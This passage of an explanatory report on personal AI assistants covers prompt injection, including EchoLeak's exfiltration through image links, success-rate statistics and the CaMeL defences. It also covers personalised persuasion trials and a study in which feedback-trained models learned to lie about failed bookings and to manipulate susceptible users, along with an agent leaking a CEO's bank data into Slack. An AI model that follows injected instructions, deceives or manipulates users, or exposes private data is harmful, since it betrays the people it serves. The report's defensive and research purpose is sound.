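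Developers could take the more limited step of removing only the writing that would help a model evade checks. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering may still be useful for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model work out when someone is watching. As with dangerous biology, though, a model with web access could still find the material while it works.

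## Hostile instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

Developers can filter a model's training data, but they have much less control over what the deployed system reads. An assistant connected to the patient's mailbox may read a stranger's email before she does, and it might follow any instructions in the email.

Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker places text in content that a model reads, and the text makes the model follow the attacker instead of its user or operator. Unlike someone who poisons training data, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a new model.

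### Why models confuse content with instructions

Suppose the patient asks an assistant to summarise this morning's emails. The model receives the developer's instructions, the patient's request and the text of the emails as one sequence of tokens. It has no separate input for commands, so it has to infer which instructions to follow. The software usually inserts markers to show where each part came from, and developers train models to prioritise instructions from the developer and the user. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them.

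Ignoring every instruction in an email would not solve the problem, because some are legitimate. The hospital may ask the patient to bring a list of her medicines, and a good assistant would add this to her to-do list. But a malicious request to forward her mail to a stranger can look much the same.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that developers can't check a model's input as strictly, because natural language has no fixed structure.

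Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into doing something its developer doesn't want. A jailbreak may only embarrass the developer, so he worries that people who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem, even though the user is usually the victim when hostile instructions come from an email.

### Three conditions for stealing data

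According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an AI system that combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- a way to send information out.

A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content. If an assistant can only read the patient's mail and show her plain text, a hostile email might make it write a false summary, but could not make it send her mail to the attacker. If she also lets the assistant browse the web, a hostile email could make it leak her mail, even though the browser has no connection to her mailbox. The assistant could include part of an email in a web address on the attacker's site and then request that page.

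The table shows what some common connections could add.

| Connection | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, read-only | Yes | Yes, in incoming mail | No |
| Permission to send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Web browser | Only on sites where she is signed in | Yes | Yes, in the addresses it requests |
| Calendar, with editing | Yes | Yes, in invitations from others | Yes, in invitations to others |
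| Bank account, read-only | Yes | Perhaps, in payment descriptions | No |

Judging each connection separately can therefore be misleading. Read-only access to a bank account prevents an assistant from moving money, but if the assistant also has a mailbox and a browser, a hostile email could make it reveal the balance. Willison warns that the Model Context Protocol encourages people to mix tools from different makers in this way. A single connector can also meet all three conditions. He cites one for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes.

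An attacker can cause damage without access to private data or a way to send it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline without knowing that anything went wrong.

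### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw of this kind to Microsoft and named it EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Copilot could access emails, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint.

The attacker only had to email an employee whose company used Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, its search could bring the hostile email into the context window along with internal documents. The email's instructions led Copilot to include an image in its answer and put confidential information in the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

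Microsoft had defences against each stage, and the attack got past all of them. The email read like ordinary business correspondence, so a program that looked for injections let it through. A filter for outside links missed the format the attacker used. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere. The attacker also wrote in the email that Copilot should not mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

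Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email by itself. The information leaked when the software displayed an answer, so a list of the actions Copilot could take would not have revealed how it could leak.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before it became public in June. The company found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection leading to actual data theft from a commercial system. But in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Willison describes it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. The new part seems to have been that the victim didn't have to click on anything.

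### How the risk grows with exposure

If each hostile item succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n items succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each hostile item independently has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and an agent reads 200 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Cutting the success rate to 0.05% reduces this to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if the number of hostile items rises to 2,000. Ordinary mail doesn't count towards that number. Connecting an assistant to more places where strangers can write is likely to expose it to more hostile items, as is letting it read incoming mail around the clock.

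The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent, so one attack's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. In practice, attacks may fail repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one situation out of 20 and never works in the others. Its average success rate is 0.5%, but even 200 attempts in one randomly chosen situation have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

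Published results show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, where independence would give almost 100%.

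Determined attackers can also succeed much more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from failures and send only the attacks that work. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had low success rates across all their attempts. But when the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A message that worked when an attacker tested it on the patient's model might therefore succeed about 50% of the time, even if the average attempt succeeds only 0.5% of the time.

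OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name that the company trained to find prompt injections. The model practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel a customer's order.

Assistants that use the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so an email that works on one may work on thousands. Dziemian and colleagues found a set of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. But a single fix can also protect many users. Once Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, sending the same email to more people would not have helped an attacker.

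### What the tests of 2026 measured

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of their competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent a harmless task and let the participant write part of something the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

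Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also has a benchmark of selected attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI report results from it in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the passage from Anthropic's card that gives the figures for Claude Opus 5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the model behind OpenAI's Dots agents.

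Both companies also run their own tests. OpenAI uses automated attacks based on GPT-Red, and Anthropic has 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack in those scenarios succeeded against Opus 5.

| Test | What the percentage measures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | Share of all attempts that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
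| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by OpenAI | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, using 1,810 selected attacks | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| OpenAI's internal test | Average failure rate per query | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% |
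| Anthropic's browser test | Attack success across 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears three times, with rates of 3.77%, 20.0% and 27.0%. The lowest is an average for single queries, and the other two are for attackers allowed 15 attempts. Those two may differ because the companies selected different attacks or used different model settings. The rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra therefore don't show that Opus 5 resists attacks four times as well.

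The measured success rate also depends on which attacks are used. In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. When the researchers tested it on 2,679 selected attacks that had each worked against at least one model, the rate was 2.5%. The 4.7% that The Decoder reports comes from another Gray Swan test, which used particularly strong attacks.

Safeguards around the model can make an even larger difference. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A buyer who compared one developer's protected product with another's unprotected model would learn little about either model.

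Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of situations, a result of zero successful attacks would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of situations. Scenarios that a developer chooses aren't a random sample, and attackers will look for the situations the developer left out.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew what action to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the competition required most attacks to stay hidden, which lowered the rates. The more resistant models took the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of attempts when attempts that a user might have noticed are included. The limit also depends on the attacker's skill. In OpenAI's copy of the competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1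 in 84% of scenarios, while people found one in 13%.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they show clear improvement. On the version of the benchmark that Anthropic reports, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On OpenAI's version, it fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety was in resistance to injection.

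These gains don't seem to follow automatically from making models more capable. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, not statistically significant link between models' resistance to attacks and their scores on a difficult science test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

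### Training models to resist

OpenAI trains GPT-Red against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then trains the models it releases on attacks written by GPT-Red.

The defenders must finish their tasks because a model could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to read email. OpenAI says the training made its models more resistant without reducing their general abilities. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

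The training has worked better against direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, than against indirect attacks, which come from outside content such as email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The lower rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger to someone who connects a mailbox.

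Astra's results suggest that the improvement extends to less familiar settings. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task came across a message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve unauthorised access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra used the board in 27% of cases but never followed the instructions.

Training still lets the assistant do open-ended work. If the patient says "deal with whatever the hospital needs", a well-trained model can read the request for a list of medicines and act on it, while ignoring a suspicious request in another email. But this defence depends on the model judging correctly every time. At Astra's average failure rate of 0.21%, a million hostile queries of the kind OpenAI tested would produce about 2,100 failures. An attacker may also invent an attack that the training did not cover. Dziemian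 and colleagues cite research in which new attacks easily beat defences with a previously reported attack success rate of 0%.

Developers can add a separate program to detect hostile text, but attackers can keep trying until one attack gets through. Willison is therefore suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. VentureBeat reports that when attackers had 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6's screen-using agent, safeguards reduced their success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

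### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach is to design the software surrounding the model so that hostile text cannot determine what the agent does, even if it misleads a model. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose the patient asks an assistant to find the hospital's latest email and put the appointment in her calendar. CaMeL would divide the work as follows:

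1. One model sees her request but not her mail. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the date and time, and create a calendar entry.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns the date and time.
4. Before each action, the software checks where the data came from and whether the security rules allow it to go to its destination.

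If the email also contains an instruction to forward the patient's mail, the second model may try to follow it, but it cannot forward anything. The program has no forwarding step, and the second model cannot add one, however the email is worded. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

CaMeL doesn't ensure that the information in the email is true. Someone who impersonates the hospital could give the wrong time, and the assistant would put it in the calendar. An attacker might also distort a summary or get the second model to leave something out. In Dziemian and colleagues' scenario, CaMeL could prevent the deadline email from being marked as read, but the patient's morning briefing might still omit it.

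Open-ended requests are harder to handle. If the patient asks the assistant to do whatever the hospital needs, the first model can't write the whole program without knowing what is in the email. Letting the email determine the next step would again expose the assistant to hostile instructions. The assistant could ask her to approve each step, but she would then be doing some of the work she wanted to delegate. Someone also has to write the security rules, and strict rules will block some useful tasks.

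Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it uses information-flow control to prevent injections deterministically. Information-flow control labels data by its source or sensitivity and enforces rules about where each kind may go. The protection depends on correct labels and suitable rules rather than on a model recognising an attack.

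Labeling the text a model reads is a weaker measure. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside email in tags and telling the model not to follow instructions between them. This may help, but it depends on the model following that rule. Keeping outside email away from the model is a stronger measure, and Microsoft reportedly added options to do this in Copilot after EchoLeak. Copilot may then miss relevant information, such as a customer's reply.

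Dziemian and colleagues recommend combining training with designs that isolate untrusted text, because models from different developers share weaknesses. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But such designs have to cover every route by which data can leave the system, and Willison notes that they don't help people who combine tools themselves. Asking users to confirm important actions also leaves gaps. Privacy International reports that OpenAI's earlier agent required confirmation before "consequential actions", but such a rule would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, where displaying an image was enough to send out the data.

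## Whether knowing a person makes an AI system better at manipulating them

Even without a prompt injection attack, an assistant could work against its user by using her personal information to serve its developer or an advertiser. After months of conversation and access to her mailbox, it may have details about her health, her family and the evenings when she feels low. Axios describes a hypothetical chatbot that uses such details to keep someone talking or sell her something, and notes that few rules directly govern this.

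AI systems can infer a great deal about people and can be very persuasive. But in the largest trials so far, basic personal data added little to their persuasiveness.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons and evidence. Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Personalisation means adapting a system's output to information it has or infers about one person, and it can serve either purpose. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but add that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence.

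Suppose an assistant has learned that the patient from the earlier examples feels low on Sunday evenings. If she has asked it to nudge her to ring her daughter at such times, a Sunday reminder helps her do something she has already decided to do. The assistant would exploit her mood if it offered her a paid meditation course then because she is less likely to think about the price, even if the offer were as polite and accurate as the reminder.

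Whether an advert is manipulative also depends on more than its accuracy. A labelled advert with the price and weight of a pair of walking shoes gives her reasons she can check, even if the seller chose her because she had asked about walking. The assistant could manipulate her with the same facts if it presented them as impartial advice when the seller had paid for the recommendation, because she would trust the advice more than she should.

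Flattery can manipulate someone without false facts. If an assistant praises every note she drafts because praise keeps people in the conversation, she learns nothing about the note from the praise, which appeals instead to her wish for approval. The effect on her is the same whether a developer planned this or training happened to produce it, so the definition of manipulation used here doesn't require intent.

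A useful check for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if she knew how the system was producing it. If she knew, she would probably accept the reminder to ring her daughter but resent the meditation offer. The check can fail, though, because people may enjoy a compliment they know is insincere.

The argument that access to personal data leads to manipulation has three premises:

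- AI systems can infer people's private traits.
- Tailoring a message to those traits makes it more influential.
- Someone has a reason to use this influence, or training produces it unasked.

Kumar and Garrabrant relied on something like the second premise when they gave manipulation as one reason to build systems that don't model people.

### Inferring private traits from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine language models on 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They asked each model to infer the writer's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time and a correct answer among its first three guesses 95.2% of the time.

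The models could often infer personal details from small clues. In one example, GPT-4 infers that a commuter lives in Melbourne from a complaint about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The models did this work at an estimated hundredth of the cost of human readers.

The researchers had no independent record of the facts, so they read the profiles and inferred what they could, sometimes with the help of web searches and forum names that the models did not see. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers. The researchers also picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and left out labels they were unsure of, so a model might do worse on a random person's comments.

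Removing obvious identifiers gave limited protection. After a commercial tool deleted places, dates, organisations and similar details, GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool worked best when writers had stated a fact outright. For the clues that human readers found hardest, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.

A chatbot can also ask users for personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4 play both a friendly chatbot, secretly instructed to learn the user's location, age and sex, and users instructed not to reveal them. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Axios that the more information a system has about someone, the more natural its requests for further private details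 can seem.

The first premise is therefore well supported for ordinary facts about people, and newer models are probably better at inferring such facts than GPT-4 was in 2023. A connected assistant may not need to infer them, since the hospital's email states that the patient has a cardiology appointment. But a manipulator would also want to know when she is lonely or easily frightened, and the experiment did not test traits like these.

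### Whether tailoring adds influence

Knowing about a person helps a persuader only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose an argument about cost moves half the population by 10 points on a 100-point scale and the other half by 6, while an argument about fairness does the reverse. A persuader with time for only one argument moves people by 8 points on average if they can't tell the two groups apart, and by 10 if they can. Knowing which group someone belongs to would help less if the persuader had time for both arguments, and wouldn't help at all if each argument moved everyone by 8 points.

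In early work on written messages, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile influenced readers significantly more than messages without such tailoring. Their paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported four studies with 1,788 participants in total. The 2025 paper *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* noted that tailoring political messages to demographic groups might add little, but suggested that it could matter more in a conversation.

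Two trials published in 2025 tested persuasion in conversation, and their results seemed to conflict. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received six facts about the participant. The researchers then measured how far participants had moved towards their opponent's side.

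The odds of greater agreement were 81.2% higher after a debate with GPT-4 using personal data than after a debate with a person who had no such data. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 in 64.4% of cases (1.812/2.812). Without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a person, but this difference was not statistically significant. Personal data did not measurably help human debaters.

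These figures compare GPT-4 with people. Measuring what the data added requires comparing GPT-4 when it had the data with GPT-4 when it didn't. That ratio is 1.812/1.219, an advantage of about 49%. The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04), but in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found an error in that calculation and revised the P value to 0.07. They now say that the comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped.

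*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, published in *Science*) reports a far larger set of trials in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data: adding it to the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and using a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. None of them added more than one percentage point to the persuasive effect.

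| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 |
| Models | GPT-4 | 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 |
| Personal data | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation | Earlier opinion on the issue and reasons for it; two of the methods added nine demographic and political facts |
| Conversation | Timed debate in which participants argued an assigned side | Two to ten turns about a political issue |
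| Effect of personal data | Odds of greater agreement 48.7% higher (95% interval: 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher) | 0.43 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval: 0.22 to 0.64) |

Since the correction, the results of the debate trial and the UK trials barely conflict. The debate trial included only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, so its result is compatible with either no benefit or a large one. The UK trials were big enough to detect a small benefit, and they found one. The format may also have made a difference, though none of the trials tested this. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than in the UK conversations, where models could offer many.

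In the UK trials, other methods worked much better than personalisation. Prompting the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. This 27% gain was about five times what personal data added. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful training method used a reward model, built from more than 56,000 conversations, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most. It raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, gained only 0.63 points on average.

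In Hagiu and Wright's terms, learning across users made the small model more persuasive than learning about one user did. A company that wanted a more persuasive assistant might therefore gain more from records of how thousands of people responded than from a detailed profile of each. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on personalisation as mixed, with some studies finding a gain of about three percentage points and others finding little or none.

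### Outperforming experts without personal data

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved political opinions 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared in advance. In a separate test, people could give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 15 pence more on average after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 than after talking to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

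The preprint reports no comparison between an AI with personal data and one without it. The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers told the AI to rely on information. The results therefore show how persuasive an AI can be without knowing someone's personal history, but not how much that history would add.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may help partly because they are more likely to include the argument a person finds convincing. If so, an AI that can make 37 claims has less need for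 a profile of the person to choose the right one.

Messages that appear to persuade people with facts could still bypass their reasoning, even without using personal data. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The researchers also think that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to question what they read.

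Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This decline is less reassuring for a personal assistant, which can return to a subject every day. The researchers did not test repeated attempts, and they point out that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may see it more as a friend than a stranger.

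### What a chatbot can sell

Companies have commercial reasons to influence their users, particularly if they sell advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well a chatbot can do this. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue and randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

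| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

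The accuracy column shows what share of the books people named as promoted really were promoted, with people who noticed no bias counted as zero. If participants had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better suited to the participants than the rest.

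Labels did not prevent this, as the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant and people who knew about the promotion still mostly followed it. The researchers later explained everything and again offered participants a dollar in place of the book. The share keeping the book then fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, so for at least some people the influence depended on not knowing about it.

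Choosing an e-book is a minor decision, and each participant completed only one shopping task. Nor did the experiment vary how much the chatbot knew about the shopper. The experiment supports the claim that a company could profit from steering people, but it shows that a company can do so without a long record of their lives.

### When training rewards approval

A system could also learn to manipulate people without being told to. Developers have reason to train models on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, because this feedback is free and reflects what users like. But a user may approve of a reply that is bad for her.

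*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of the danger. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the reactions of simulated users played by other models. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that had pleased the users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

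In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist. The researchers had only 2% of them reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit, and gave it background on each user that hinted at traits such as gullibility. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

A simplified calculation shows why training has this effect. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of honest advice. A model that can't tell the two groups apart does best by being honest with everyone, which gets approval 98% of the time. Personal information that identifies the 2% lets the model raise this to 100% by encouraging them and staying honest with the rest. Training then rewards the harmful behaviour, even if nobody at the company wants it.

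Ordinary tests could easily miss a problem that affects so few people. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic and flattering answers. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model learned to talk people out of their trips instead of lying to them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

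Williams and colleagues simulated their users and chose what the susceptible ones would reward, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They expect ratings from paid reviewers to carry less of this risk, because a model usually has no information about the reviewer and so can't target that person's weaknesses.

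OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also said that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

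Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the role of stored context more directly, using two weeks of interactions from 38 people. Models tended to give overly affirmative answers more often when they had this context. The largest increases came with memory profiles of the user, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the patient says her palpitations are only stress and she might skip the cardiologist, an assistant with a record of how much she dislikes hospitals might be more likely to agree.

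Some models also became more sycophantic when the researchers gave them invented context that did not come from the user. Part of the effect may therefore come from having a long context, regardless of what it reveals about the user. However, a second kind of sycophancy, in which a model reflects the user's own viewpoint, increased only when the model could accurately infer that viewpoint.

A sycophantic answer can strengthen a mistaken belief and make someone want to continue the conversation without changing their mind. Jain and Park measured the models' answers but not how those answers affected people. Their study adds to the evidence that personal context can alter a model's behaviour in an unwanted way, but it does not show that the model becomes better at getting people to do what a company wants.

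### The missing experiment

None of these trials tested a system that had both a commercial aim and months of someone's intimate history. The bookselling chatbot had no long record of its customers, and the models in Jain and Park's study had short personal histories and no commercial aim.

A longer history might have a much larger effect than a demographic profile. It could show which subjects worry a person and when she tends to give in, and a system that talked to her every day could learn from its failed attempts to persuade her. Bengio and colleagues report that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive. But the first few facts might contain most of the useful information, and a person who has used an assistant for months may have learned when to ignore it.

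Researchers could test this with volunteers who have used an assistant for a long time. They could give a shopping chatbot access to the stored history of a randomly chosen half of the volunteers, then compare how many in each group chose sponsored products. If 61.2% did so without the history and the history added five percentage points, the researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting that many people willing to share private conversations would be difficult, and Bengio and colleagues note that realistic tests of manipulation raise ethical concerns. A company with millions of users could make the same comparison in routine product testing, and outsiders might never see the result.

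## Disclosures and actions that nobody asked for

A company may want its assistant to influence users, and an attacker may want it to leak their mail. An assistant can also do harm when everyone involved wants it to behave well. It might disclose a private fact, for example, or take a step that its user never requested. These failures have three main causes:

- An assistant that has good reason to hold some information misjudges who else may know it.
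- Information collected for one purpose comes within reach of agents working on something else.
- An agent uses what it has read to pursue a goal at someone's expense.

Narrower access would prevent some of these harms completely, but would only make others rarer or less serious.

### Contextual integrity

Secrecy is a poor test of whether an assistant has respected someone's privacy. The patient from the earlier examples wants her cardiologist to know about her heart and her daughter to know when the appointment is, so an assistant that shared nothing would be acting against her wishes.

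The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in her 2004 article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity". On her view, people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Researchers usually describe each flow by five parameters:

- the subject, the person the information is about;
- the sender, who passes it on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
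- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a bank balance;
- the terms of transmission, for example in confidence, with the subject's consent or because a law requires it.

Changing one parameter can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation. The hospital may tell the daughter when the appointment is, because the patient named her as an escort. Telling the patient's manager would break the norms of medical care, even though the subject, the sender and the information would be the same.

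The theory identifies what to check, but someone still has to work out what the norms are. People disagree about how much a manager should know about an employee's health, and there are few settled norms for software that reads a person's mail and then writes to others on her behalf.

### A bank report in a company Slack channel

In October 2026 an AI agent sent financial information about Shane Mac, chief executive of the start-up XMTP Labs, to the wrong recipients. Mac used Grok Bot, an always-on agent from SpaceXAI (often still called xAI). According to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, he had given one agent, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts and linked another, "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack account.

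An employee sent Mac a screenshot of a Slack message showing Mac's bank balances, the costs of building work on a house, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that Mac had wanted a monthly summary for himself alone, but other executives could read the message for about two hours.

| Parameter | The report Mac wanted | The report that appeared |
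|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mac | Mac |
| Sender | His finance agent | An agent posting under his name |
| Recipient | Mac | Executives at his company |
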